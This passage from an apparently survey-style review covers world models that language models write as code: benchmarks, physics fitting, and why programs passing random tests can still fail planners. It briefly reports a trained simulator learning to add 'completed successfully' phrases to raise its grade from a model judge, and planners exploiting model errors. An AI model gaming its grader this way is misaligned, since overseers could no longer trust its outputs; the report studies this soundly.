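The better predictions made little difference to play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the Qwen3-Coder planner reached five of eight subgoals with Mind-Studio, with PoE-World, and with a language model's direct predictions. It also reached five when it could look ahead in the real game, so the planner, rather than the predictions, limited progress there. Dong and colleagues note that the more accurate predictor did at least as well in 44 of 56 comparisons across games and planners. But it did better in only 16, tied in 28, and did worse in 12. PoE-World also had to run without its own planner, which was too slow for the test. The study shows that one program can predict at least as well as many, but not which is better for planning.

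### Looking right and behaving right

*WorldCoder-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to the WorldCoder agent, measures how well language models write interactive 3D worlds for a web browser, such as physics simulations and small games. Each world must expose its internal state, including positions, speeds and settings. A script then presses buttons or drags objects and checks whether the states before and after follow rules that the model hasn't seen.

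Suppose a world contains a falling ball and a slider for gravity. Moving the slider may change the number beside it without changing how fast the ball falls. A screenshot can't reveal this fault because the scene may still look right, but a planner that used the program would mispredict every fall after moving the slider.

Nine frontier models averaged 21.7% on a core set of 205 difficult tasks and 36.0% on a broader set of 1,621. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 27.8% and 42.1%. On the core tasks, its worlds passed 66.2% of the checks for required controls and other features, 46.1% of the checks on the state, and only 26.3% of the checks on what happens after an action. When GPT-5.4 judged worlds from screenshots, its verdicts had almost no correlation with the scripted tests (−0.07). Even an agent that could try out a world and read its code approved 45.6% of the worlds that scored below 30%.

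Among 596 worlds in which no action worked correctly, the main fault was usually a state with the wrong variable names or types (42.8%) or a control that had no effect on the state (40.8%). Violations of physics made up only 0.4%, but more worlds may have had faulty physics, because a world whose controls do nothing may never reach a test of its physics. Some worlds may also have behaved better than their scores suggest, because many of the faults were misnamed variables.

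Each model had one attempt and couldn't run its code, so these scores are best compared with those of the first drafts in the repair loop. The models also date from April 2026 or earlier. Still, a draft can look finished when it is far from fit for planning, so a repair loop for such worlds has to test the state after each action.

### Choosing the kind of physics before the numbers

Repair can fail if the program has the wrong kind of equation. In Reacher, for example, an arm with two joints has to touch a target. An action turns the joints, and their angles determine the fingertip's position. Some language models wrote programs that moved the fingertip directly, as if it were a free particle, and no choice of constants can make such a program behave like the arm.

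Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, separate the two decisions. For each environment, the system has a few templates for how things might move. It runs short experiments to choose between them, such as checking whether a block keeps sliding after a push. It then fits the constants in the chosen template by minimising

Σₜ ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖²

where sₜ is the recorded state and ŝₜ the predicted one. Each prediction starts from the previous prediction, not from the recorded state, so the fitting penalises errors that build up over several steps.

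The table shows the percentage of 50 tasks completed in each environment. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in Cube, a gripper moves a cube. The first three rows are adapted versions of earlier systems, and Qwen3-Coder wrote the programs for these versions. All the methods could read the exact state.

| World model | Two rooms | Reacher | PushT | Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
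| GIF-MCTS | 6 | 20 | 0 | 66 | 23.0 |
| WorldCoder | 60 | 6 | 0 | 74 | 35.0 |
| POMDP Coder | 98 | 18 | 0 | 66 | 45.5 |
| VisualPatchWorld | 96 | 72 | 22 | 86 | 69.0 |
| VisualPatchWorld, best plans checked in MuJoCo | 100 | 100 | 96 | 84 | 95.0 |
| MuJoCo only | 100 | 100 | 96 | 94 | 97.5 |

VisualPatchWorld's average was 23.5 points above that of the best earlier system, though a neural world model has averaged 85.8% on these tasks from images. The comparison is also less even than it looks, because VisualPatchWorld's templates came with the system and no language model wrote the programs it used. The result therefore shows how much the right kind of equation helps, but not that a language model can find it without a list of templates.

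Contact remained difficult to model even with the right template. In one PushT episode, the block moved 140 pixels in total, but VisualPatchWorld's program predicted only 16. A small error in predicting when the pusher touches the block can make a good plan look useless.

### Calling a physics engine

A written program can describe the bodies and joints and use an engine such as MuJoCo to calculate the forces. Bai and Xiong's system evaluates every candidate plan with its fitted program, then re-evaluates only the best 30% in MuJoCo. In PushT, this raised success from 22% to 96%, with 70% fewer engine runs than planning in MuJoCo alone.

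In this test, however, MuJoCo was also the environment, so it already had the correct shapes, masses and friction. A robot at a real table can run the same engine but has to estimate those quantities.

Suppose a robot pushes a block across a level table with a force of 3 newtons, and the block accelerates at 2 m/s². With mass m, friction coefficient μ and gravity g = 9.8 m/s², the acceleration is

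a = F/m − μg

This observation fits a block of 1.5 kg on a frictionless table, a block of 1 kg with μ = 0.10, or one of 0.5 kg with μ = 0.41. More pushes with the same force would not distinguish between them, but a different experiment can. If the robot lets go when the block is moving at 2 m/s and the block slides another 0.5 metres, friction must be slowing it by 4 m/s². This gives μ = 0.41 and therefore a mass of 0.5 kg.

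*DexForge* (2026), a system for robot hands that doesn't use a language model, gives an idea of how much there is to estimate. It starts every object with the same values: a mass of 0.2 kg, a friction coefficient of 1, no contact offset, and a standard moment of inertia (resistance to turning). When testing transfer to MuJoCo, it fits the first three to a recording with plenty of contact and leaves the inertia unchanged. *D-REX* (2026) has a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, draft the scene file for the engine, and then adjusts the object's mass until the simulated motion matches what happened when a robot handled the object.

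*EMPIRIC* (2026) combines a physics engine with the repair loop. The agent gets a simulator for the visible physics and writes code only for hidden mechanisms, such as a latch. It can mark constants as unknown, fit them to the recordings, and then replay the recordings to find the remaining errors. Without fitting the constants first, it might discard a correct rule because a wrong constant made the replay fail. The agent still has to propose the hidden mechanisms itself, because fitting can't add one that is missing from the code.

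### Turning images into objects

Nearly all these systems depend on an outside source to identify objects. OneLife receives a complete list of objects and their attributes, and TESS works with text. PoE-World and Mind-Studio use OCAtari, a tool that extracts objects from an Atari game's memory. For PoE-World, Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct this tool by hand for both games, which made testing on the whole Atari collection impractical.

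Bai and Xiong found that a vision-language model was good at naming objects but bad at locating them. In PushT, the positions from Qwen3.5 had a typical error of 236 pixels, compared with 1.8 pixels for a hand-built tool that separates objects by colour. The model is therefore a poor replacement for the tool when a program has to calculate whether a pusher touches a block.

Even with hand-built tools, getting the current state from images lowered VisualPatchWorld's average planning success from 69% to 61%. The effect was clearest in Reacher with the MuJoCo check, where success fell from 100% to 70%. The physics was the same in both cases, but the tool could reliably find only the fingertip and the target, not the joint angles.

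The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are easier in this respect, because every cell has one of 16 exact colours. For these games, a coding agent can write its own code to convert the picture into objects, as Rodionov's does. Courtis and colleagues have the language model describe the objects in ordinary language first and turn the description into code later. Early in a game, this took fewer actions, rewrites and tokens than working only in code. Describing them first lets the agent revise what counts as an object before much code depends on it.

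With camera images, an error in detecting objects can also look like an error in the rules. If the extractor places a block five pixels too far left, the transition function will seem to have predicted the wrong position, and the repair loop may change a rule that was right. Bai and Xiong avoided this by fitting the programs to exact states from the simulator and using images only during planning, but a robot in a real kitchen has no exact states to learn from.

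## Does passing the tests show that the program is right where planning needs it?

A program can pass every test and still be wrong where the planner relies on it. A repair loop accepts a program once it reproduces the recorded play, much of which comes from random actions. The planner then uses the program to search for the rare sequences of actions that win a game or earn a large reward, and random play may never have reached the states along those sequences.

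Planners are also more likely than random tests to run into errors that make a plan look too good. Suppose a program correctly predicts at most 5 points for each of 999 plans, but predicts 10 points for one plan that really earns nothing. A test of ten randomly chosen plans has a 1% chance of including the faulty prediction, while a planner that compares all 1,000 plans always picks that plan. The opposite error, which makes a good plan look bad, is harder to discover because the agent never tries the plan.

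### Earlier work on planning with flawed models

The classic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It concerns a fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and limits how far the total reward that a world model predicts for it can be from the total it really earns. Later rewards count for less, with a weight of γ^t for a reward t steps ahead. For rewards between 0 and 1, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives the lemma as

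|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is the policy's true total reward, and V̂ is the predicted total. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action, and ε_T is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next states.

If γ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total. Even with perfect rewards and an ε_T of only 0.01, the limit on the prediction's error is 49.5. The limit is loose because the proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, and the total eventually exceeds 100%. For a deterministic program, a single wrong next state anywhere makes ε_T as large as it can be, so the limit exceeds 100 and doesn't rule out any possible error.

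A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions the policy visits inside the model. This average is closer to what matters in planning. An acceptance test also averages errors, but over recorded play.

World models are trained to be accurate, but agents use them to earn reward, and even a highly accurate model can make errors that reduce that reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem. According to *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a model's accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the chosen actions. The gap between accuracy and return in the Gym experiments is an example of this problem in models written as code. In *stable-worldmodel*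 (2026), prediction error also correlated poorly with planning success for both of the newer neural models tested.

More search can make plans worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied neural world models and executed the planner's current plan after every round of the cross-entropy method. In a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, 56% of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the outcomes that the model predicted for these plans kept improving. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

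*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that, for large sets of policies, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the model gets the whole ranking right or rates all policies the same. The proof shows that such a pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or how much reward would be lost if it did.

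### A tiebreak that random play rarely reaches

Javier Aguilar Martín measured this effect for written programs in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, published in July 2026. The main test game is a small chess variant from DeepMind's study of board and card games. Each side has infantry, cavalry and a general on a 5 × 5 board, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general. A game still undecided after 100 moves is normally a draw, but Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the side with more pieces.

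The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%, because random play usually ends well before the limit. According to the paper, it decides about half of games played competently, by MCTS planners. That figure is probably too high, because only 43% of such games reached the limit in the original variant, and 27.5% did in a later measurement with the tiebreak.

To isolate the effect of the tiebreak rule, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that lacked only that rule. A planner with this program played 2,400 games against a planner with the true rules, and two planners with the true rules played another 2,400 against each other. Each planner ran 600 trials per move. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from the rules without the tiebreak and 20 from the complete rules. Each program had to reproduce 40 random games perfectly to pass. Draws count as half a win.

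| Program used by the planner | Passed the test | Win rate | Loss compared with fair play (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | – | 0.495 | – |
| Hand-written, no tiebreak | – | 0.404 | 0.091 (0.065 to 0.117) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, rules without tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.154 (0.135 to 0.173) |
| GPT-5.4 mini, complete rules | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.024 (0.000 to 0.047) |

Whether a program without the tiebreak passed depended almost entirely on whether the tiebreak had decided any of the recorded games. It had in ten of the 20 runs, and none of those programs passed. In the other ten, nine passed and one failed because of unrelated mistakes. All nine did worse than fair play. They lost more than the hand-written program did, perhaps because they also contained other small errors. Even the programs written from the complete rules did slightly worse than the true game.

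A program with such an error can still have high average accuracy on the states that its own planner visits. The programs without the tiebreak were at least 98% accurate on those states, because the tiebreak affects less than 1% of them.

### How many random games are enough?

If the tiebreak decides a random game with probability r, one game misses it with probability 1 − r. For N independent games, the probability that all of them miss it is

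(1 − r)^N

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, (1 − r)^N is 0.36. To bring it below 5%, N must be greater than log 0.05 / log(1 − r) = 116.9, so the test needs at least 117 games.

| Share of random games that the rule decides | Missed by 5 games | Missed by 40 games | Missed by 200 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 1.5% | less than 0.1% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 96% | 82% |

If a rare rule comes up in a fraction r of games, it takes about 3/r games to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Replaying the same 40 games after every repair doesn't make the test stricter, because only new games count towards the total. Five random games, the number DeepMind's study used to write its programs, would miss a rule like the tiebreak 88% of the time.

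Aguilar Martín multiplies the miss probability by the loss in play to get the expected harm:

danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

For the chess variant, this is 0.091 × 0.36 = 0.033, counting a rejected program as harmless. Omitting a common rule does little harm because the test will catch the omission. Omitting a rare one does harm only if the planner reaches it much more often than random play does. When Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7%. The share for planners stayed between 18% and 28%, so a missing tiebreak rule became harder for the test to catch but no less important for planning.

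Parts of this can be proved. The miss probability is exact if the games are independent. No learner can recover the tiebreak rule from recordings in which it never came up, because a program with the rule and one without it return the same output for every recorded transition, and any score based on those outputs will be the same for both. Only the written rules or prior knowledge can give a reason to prefer the right program.

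Another theorem limits how much a faulty program can lower the planner's win rate. Suppose a planner with the true rules and a planner with the faulty program use the same random numbers against the same opponent. They make identical moves until the search first consults a state where the program is wrong. Their results can therefore differ only in games where this happens, so the win rate can't fall by more than the probability of such a game. This limit is useless if the search consults one of these states in every game.

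The remaining figures, including the 2.5% and the loss of 0.091, are measurements that apply to this game and this planner. In these measurements, the loss stays about the same as the rule becomes rarer, but this may not hold in other games.

### When random tests are enough

Aguilar Martín first looked for the problem in games with complete rules and didn't find it. Two small OpenAI models wrote programs for a 6 × 6 version of tic-tac-toe, the chess variant without the tiebreak, and a board game called Trike. Programs that passed the random test were also right, or almost right, on the states that planners visited, with accuracy dropping by at most 0.8 percentage points. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable states found no mistake that could affect a planner.

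It was also hard to find a rule that was both rare and decisive. In Connect Four, the added rules that made a large difference to planners decided 12% to 38% of random games, so a 40-game test would almost certainly include them. A rule that never came up in random play made no difference to planners either. Aguilar Martín tried only six rules before designing the tiebreak, so the study shows that such gaps can exist but not how common they are. They seem most likely in games where good players survive long enough to reach situations that random players don't.

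### A planner that keeps driving into a wall

The planner lost some games because the program lacked the tiebreak. In a follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), the planner lost almost all of its reward because the program lacked a wall. A cart can earn a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large reward. In one version, random actions hit the wall in 1.1% of runs, so there is a 63% chance that 40 runs all miss it.

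A planner using a program that left out the wall drove the cart to the right in every episode. The cart got stuck at the wall, and the planner kept choosing the same plan because the program still predicted that the cart would pass through. The planner's average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the true dynamics. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini wrote such programs from 20 different samples in which the cart never touched the wall. All 20 programs passed the test but led the planner to drive the cart into the wall.

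The loss also depends on the planner. The planner in these runs tried long stretches of constant force, which carried the imagined cart to the large reward. With the cross-entropy method, the missing wall caused almost no loss, because that search rarely simulated the cart going past the wall's position. But a search that explores less can also miss real distant rewards, so it isn't necessarily better.

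### Can examples teach the missing rule?

Aguilar Martín tried to repair the chess programs by giving the models examples of the tiebreak. Most of these runs used GPT-5.4 mini, and two also used the larger GPT-5.4.

| Added to the incomplete rules | Examples of the tiebreak | Test accuracy | Rule learned | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0 | 1.000 | No | 0.28 |
| Games between planners | about 2 | 0.9996 | No | 0.28 |
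| Three rounds of games by the program's own planner, with correct results | 3 to 11 | up to 0.997 | No | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Positions from real games | 54 | 0.959 (both models) | No | 0.35 (mini), 0.42 (large) |
| Artificial positions | 115 | 0.916 (mini), 0.004 (large) | No | 0.35 (mini), 0.05 (large) |
| The missing rule and artificial positions | 115 | 1.000 | Yes | 0.53 |

Each row comes from one run per model and 30 or 40 games, so the win rates are very rough. But the code shows clearly whether a program contains the rule. The mistake showed up as lower accuracy on the examples, but the models didn't work out the rule from them. When the description included the rule, GPT-5.4 mini wrote it correctly on the first attempt.

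A larger experiment gave the models up to 200 games at the start and new games after each repair. All 120 programs lacked the tiebreak, but these runs are weak evidence of whether the models can infer it. Aguilar Martín later found that the error messages had cut off the correct results and that the first prompt showed only the opening moves of a game, so the models had hardly ever seen the rule at work. After correcting the messages, Aguilar Martín repeated the experiment 12 times. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, though nine got everything else right.

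These results contrast with ARC-AGI-3, where coding agents work out the rules of entire games from play. The model alone can't explain the difference, because Rodionov's agent completed eight of the public games with GPT-5.4, the same model that failed to learn one tiebreak from 54 examples.

Whether a model finds a missing rule seems to depend partly on the kind of rule. In the follow-up, the same two models found a missing wall, or a similar stop on a pendulum, in 105 of 111 attempts where the recordings included a collision. The recordings show this kind of rule directly, because the cart always ends up at position 8 with a speed of 0. To find the tiebreak, however, a model has to count the pieces and notice that the count matters only at move 100.

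The models also failed in all 156 attempts to find a two-dimensional region that stops anything entering it. When the prompt stated that the region was a circle and gave its centre, GPT-5.4 worked out the exact radius in 20 of 20 attempts. When the prompt said only that the region was a circle, GPT-5.4 failed in all 20, although a standard formula for fitting a circle recovered the region from 12 of the same 20 samples. When the collisions were better spread out, the formula recovered the region from all 20 samples, but GPT-5.4 still failed on every one.

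This suggests that tools help. The models in Aguilar Martín's experiments received examples as text and returned a revised program. A coding agent can write a script that fits a circle or compares the piece counts in every drawn and won game. It can also choose its next experiment instead of relying on recordings someone else selected. *Schema* (2026) combines such experiments with a replay of the full history to check that a repair hasn't broken a rule the agent learned earlier.

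Reliance on the written description may also have contributed. In a small test, Claude Sonnet examined the mismatched results and concluded that a draw at the limit "already matched the specification". An ARC-AGI-3 agent has no description to mislead it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the cart's description also left out the wall, and the models used the data to correct the omission. No study has varied these factors one at a time. A simple next step would be to give a coding agent the chess variant and the same 54 positions.

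Better inference from an agent's recordings would not remove the miss probability, because the agent has no evidence for a rule it never encounters.

### A wrong guess about hidden information

The same problem affects the inference functions that planners use in games with hidden information. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show this in its purest form. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1, and has to make eight safe moves. The safe move on a player's turn number k, counting from zero, is

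a = (k + type) mod 2

Any other move loses at once. Each type has a different safe move, so one move reveals the opponent's type. After the eight moves, each player guesses the other's type, and the better guess wins.

Two random players survive all 16 moves in only one game out of 65,536, so a test with 2,000 random games has a 97% chance of never reaching the final guess. Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that is correct until the final round and then returns the wrong type. It passed all 8,156 checks in such a test, but the planner that used it lost all 1,200 games. With a correct function, both players guess right and every game is a draw. Going through the four combinations of types proves that the error lowers the planner's score by exactly half a point per game.

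Beacon is an artificial game, and no language model wrote its faulty function. Simple poker games don't have this problem. In three-card Kuhn poker, 80 random games have a more than 99% chance of covering all 12 situations a player can face. Long betting sequences require players to keep raising, but good players often fold or call instead, so random play covers most of what good players do.

A test that checks only transitions can't detect a wrong inference function. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote programs for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the description left out this rule, the program predicted every transition correctly but returned the right observation in only 2% of cases, because it showed the players the centre.

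### Testing where the planner looks

A more relevant test would use the states that a planner consults while searching. Dong and colleagues came close to this on Montezuma's Revenge, where the program was more accurate on the planner's chosen actions than on states from random play. Accuracy can therefore be higher or lower in this kind of test than in one that uses random play.

When a program is tested on states that a planner reaches during search, a single mismatch should be enough to reject it, because a program with 98% accuracy may be missing only the decisive rule. The states should also come from more than one planner. If a program wrongly makes a strong move look weak, the planner using it will avoid that move, and a test built only from that planner's states will never check it.

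Adding competent games to the test set is simpler. If a rule decides a quarter of competent games, 11 such games are enough to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, compared with 117 random games for the tiebreak. More generally, suppose that a share λ of N new test games comes from competent play. If a finished program passes them all, then with 95% confidence, a competent game runs into an undetected error with a probability of at most about

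3 / (λN)

With 8,000 games, half of them played competently, this is less than 0.1%. The guarantee covers only the kind of competent play in the test set, and it assumes the test detects every error that occurs. In Beacon, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules. The faulty function then failed four of 8,190 checks.

Records of competent play are hard to get before there is a correct program to plan with. If someone already has the true rules as code, a planner can produce them, but then there is less need for a language model to write a program. Otherwise, they have to come from human experts or from an agent that is still learning. In DeepMind's study, the language model wrote the programs from random games, but the set used to measure the finished programs' accuracy included MCTS play.

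The games also have to be new to the program. In the follow-up, 650 programs reproduced their own samples perfectly, but 40 of them failed on a fresh sample of the same size. Of those 40, 39 made errors only at a wall or another boundary.

### Searching for mistakes

A tester can search for errors instead of waiting for one to appear during a game. One search found the error in the Beacon function after 17 states by always exploring the deepest reachable state first. But Beacon is unusually easy to search, because every unsafe move ends the game. In most games, the number of states grows exponentially with depth, and a search that finds no errors proves the program correct only if it covers every reachable state.

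*Where World Models Break* (2026) looks for legal inputs on which a world model predicts badly and checks whether the failure persists with different random seeds and small legal changes. Software researchers use a related method called counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a verifier either proves a program correct or returns an input on which it fails. *PatchWorld* (2026) applies this method to executable world models. But if the verifier is just a set of recordings, finding no counterexample means only that the recordings contain none.

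A tester who doesn't have the true rules can compare several programs that fit the same recordings and look for states where their predictions differ. An agent can then try to reach one of those states in the real game. This can settle a question that the recordings left open, but it can't reveal a rule that all the programs lack. If they were all written from the description without the tiebreak, they may all predict a draw.

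### Judging a program by play

Play in the real environment measures what matters most, but it is an inefficient way to find errors. It takes about 470 games with each program to distinguish a win rate of 0.404 from one of 0.495 with 80% reliability. The result also depends on the opponent, and it doesn't show which rule is wrong. With one mismatched transition, we can reject the same program immediately and see where to look for the error. Tian and colleagues' method of executing intermediate plans takes less work than play, and it can also show when more search starts to do harm. They suggest starting with about 50 problems.

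An agent in an unfamiliar game can at least treat each plan as a test of the program, as the executor in Rodionov's system does. This works well when a wrong move does little harm. It is much less suitable for a robot, which could fall off a table the first time it mispredicts its distance from the edge.

The planner can also work around the program's errors without repairing them. In the cart experiments, Aguilar Martín made the planner reject any plan that passed through a place where a prediction had already failed. After one collision with the wall, the cart turned round and headed for the smaller reward. The method was less reliable with a round obstacle, and in the hardest version the planner remained stuck in 7 of 20 episodes.

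When someone knows the rules, the easiest safeguard is to check that the description includes all of them, especially how games end and what happens at time limits. GPT-5.4 mini learned the tiebreak from a single sentence after failing to learn it from 54 examples.

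## Is a program better than the other ways of predicting what happens next?

A flawed program may still be the best predictor available, so we have to compare its errors with those of the alternatives. When someone can state a world's rules, a program is tens of thousands of times faster than a language model and usually far more accurate. It loses much of this advantage when it has to work from camera images or when nobody can write the rules down. In puzzle games, the strongest coding agents now do almost as well with written notes as with a carefully checked program.

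### Speed

Dainese and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo and the programs it had written on ten recorded transitions.

| Environment | Numbers in each observation | GPT-4 Turbo | Program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2.2 s | 0.00005 s | 44,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6.1 s | 0.0001 s | 61,000 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 146.7 s | 0.0001 s | 1.5 million |

The ratio grows with the size of the state because a language model has to write out every number token by token. The paper's appendix refers to seven orders of magnitude, but these times give six at most. Schwoebel and colleagues measured a similar gap with a small model on a laptop. Their program took 14,997 steps per second and the language model took 0.32, a ratio of about 47,000.

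GPT-4 Turbo got none of the sampled predictions right. Its CartPole program was perfect, so there the program was both faster and more accurate than the model. Its Humanoid program, in the last row, was also faster, but its accuracy was only 0.43, so both predictors were bad.

A language model also has to write and repair the program first, but planning requires so many predictions that the program soon saves more model calls than it took to create. Even the 500 calls that Lehrach and colleagues allowed for gin rummy are fewer than the predictions in a single search with 1,000 trials.

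Speed matters much less to an agent that makes only a few predictions per move, such as one for each of three links on a web page. Li and colleagues describe web agents that use a language model to predict, in a sentence or two, what each click would change. In one study they cite, such short descriptions were about as useful as predictions of the whole page for looking a step or two ahead, but they got worse faster than the alternatives as the agent looked further ahead.

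### Accuracy of language models

Schwoebel and colleagues' programs got every 20-step prediction right, while the language model got none right. The language model made its first mistake after about two steps on average in two of their three small worlds, and after about 11 in the third.

They also tested how this affects planning. One of the worlds simulates a software team that can ship features, fix bugs or clean up its code. Every four units of "debt" (untidy code) add one bug at each step. After 12 steps, the score is the number of shipped features, minus the bugs, minus half the debt.

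| How the agent chose its actions | Score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Search three steps ahead with the program | 7.5 | 0.03 s |
| Search three steps ahead with the true rules | 7.5 | under 0.01 s |
| Search two steps ahead with the language model | 0.0 | 86 s |
| A simple rule, no search | 5.0 | – |
| Random actions | 3.8 | – |

Planning with the language model was worse than acting at random, but this result needs some caution. When the system couldn't parse the language model's reply, it treated the action as having no effect, so a formatting error could make a useful action look useless. The study doesn't say how often this happened. The language model also searched one step less and had only 7 billion parameters.

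The best language models of 2026 are much stronger, but they still make many mistakes of this kind. *GlobeBench* tested 20 models on 1,632 predictions about code, business software, games, mathematics and dialogue, with one attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at about 50%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.13%. All 20 models failed on 631 of the tasks.

The difficulty depended mostly on how far an action's effects reached. The models averaged 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only the objects it named, and 5.1% when it also changed other objects. GPT-6 Astra got 34.3% of this last group right. Four Claude models declined many tasks, which counted as failures and lowered the averages somewhat.

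One of the hardest tasks has a hidden number that never appears on the screen and that earlier actions set or changed 49 times. A program would keep this number in a variable, but a language model has to work it out. After 720 turns, the model must use the number to decide whether to allow a request. GPT-6 Astra got the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, though it then applied all the rules correctly to that number.

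The benchmark is a limited measure of language models. A prediction fails if any part is wrong, and most of the hardest tasks are long artificial histories generated for the benchmark. It also covers only single transitions, so it doesn't show how errors accumulate. It does show that an exact program exists for each of these environments, because every correct answer comes from running software, but it doesn't test whether a language model could write that program.

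*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier by giving the models the complete current state and the source code of the tool that acts on it, so they only had to work out what the code would do. It tested seven leading models, with extended reasoning switched off, on 400 tool calls in 167 simulated software systems, such as one for managing mutual funds.

The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. With exactly five changes, no model was correct more than 4% of the time. Some of these failures were unavoidable because a few tools record the time of the call, which a model can't predict. Still, running the code gives the answer directly, so predicting its output makes sense only if the code can't be run.

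These errors often did not show in the models' replies. A tool call returns a message, such as a confirmation, and also updates the stored data. For four of the seven models, the message was exactly right in 50% to 64% of the cases where the stored data was wrong after three or more changes. An agent that reads only the message would miss these errors.

### Language models trained to be simulators

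Most of the models in these tests are general-purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two language models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained specifically to predict how environments respond. Their training data contained more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, code repositories, search engines, other software tools, Android phones, websites and desktop computers.

On the team's own benchmark, the larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, compared with 54.74 for the same model without this training and 58.25 for GPT-5.4. Another language model assigns these scores by comparing each prediction with the real response and grading its format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness, so they are not percentages of correct predictions. On *GlobeBench*, which requires the whole state to be right, the smaller model scored 14.46%, below most of the general-purpose models, although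 many of those are larger and newer.

Grading by a language model also caused a problem during training. The simulator learned to add phrases saying that an operation had completed successfully, because these raised its grade. The team countered this partly by checking some predictions with ordinary code, since such phrases can't raise the grade given by a script that compares states exactly.

The evidence for such simulators comes more from training agents than from planning. The team used the larger model to simulate 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles tasks such as email and scheduling. Training in these environments raised an agent's score on one test of such tasks from 47.9 to 55.0. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the score didn't improve (47.8).

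In another experiment, search agents trained in an invented world scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. The invented world had two advantages. Agents couldn't answer from memory, and the team could make the simulator return incomplete results so agents had to keep searching.

An inaccurate simulator can thus be good enough for an agent to practise in, because the agent sees thousands of varied situations and no single prediction decides what it learns. But the danger from the previous section remains. *GlobeBench* warns that training will teach the agent to exploit any errors in the simulator that it can.

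Writing a program also takes far less data than training a simulator. Dainese and colleagues used about ten trajectories per environment. Li and colleagues cite text-game simulators with about 99% accuracy per step, but the study that produced them used 40,000 to 70,000 trajectories for each of five text environments. However, a trained simulator can handle a new website or phone app without anyone writing a new program for it.

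Li and colleagues sort existing text world models by the kind of world they describe and by whether they use ordinary language, structured data or code. For social worlds, such as conversations with customers, they list models that use ordinary language or structured data, but none written as code.

### Neural networks trained on transitions

A small neural network is fast enough for planning, so the main questions are how much data it needs and how well it handles unfamiliar states. Schwoebel and colleagues compared networks with programs in the software-team world. The language model is normally given the rules and the network isn't, so any advantage of the program could come from knowing the rules rather than from being code. To separate the two, they also had a 7-billion-parameter model write a program from only 1,000 recorded transitions, the same data the network got.

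| Predictor | Information | Exact predictions | Exact predictions, values ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Written rules | 100% | 100% |
| Program | 1,000 transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Small neural network | 1,000 transitions | 40% | 0% |
| Copy the most similar recorded case | 1,000 transitions | 17% | 0% |

With the same information, the program was hardly better than the network on familiar values. Most of its advantage there came from the written rules. On larger values, using a program instead of a network mattered. A rule such as "one bug for every four units of debt" works at any scale, while training on small numbers alone does not ensure that a network extends the pattern correctly. Ten times as much data raised the network's score to 50% on familiar values but left it at 0% on the larger ones.

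Two other language models, with 20 and 30 billion parameters, scored no higher than 43% when working from recordings. The larger one reproduced about 90% of the recorded transitions but predicted only 33% of the test cases. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that random play contains too little information to determine the debt rule, because it seldom builds up much debt.

To test this, they listed 108 possible versions of the rules and eliminated those that contradicted the observations. Random actions failed to narrow the list to one version for two of five hidden rules. An agent that chose actions to tell the remaining versions apart identified all five, in 11.2 steps on average. This supports their explanation, but a script eliminated the versions, so the test doesn't show that a language model would find the rule from the better data.

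These networks were small and simple, so their results are weak evidence about large systems like DreamerV3. Schwoebel and colleagues compare a program with DreamerV3 on a MiniGrid task with a locked door and a key. The program produced an 11-step solution without any practice, while DreamerV3 needed 9,640 interactions to succeed once. But DreamerV3 had to learn from images, whereas the program already contained the rules and had access to the exact state. The comparison shows how valuable that information is, and Schwoebel and colleagues say it isn't a contest between methods.

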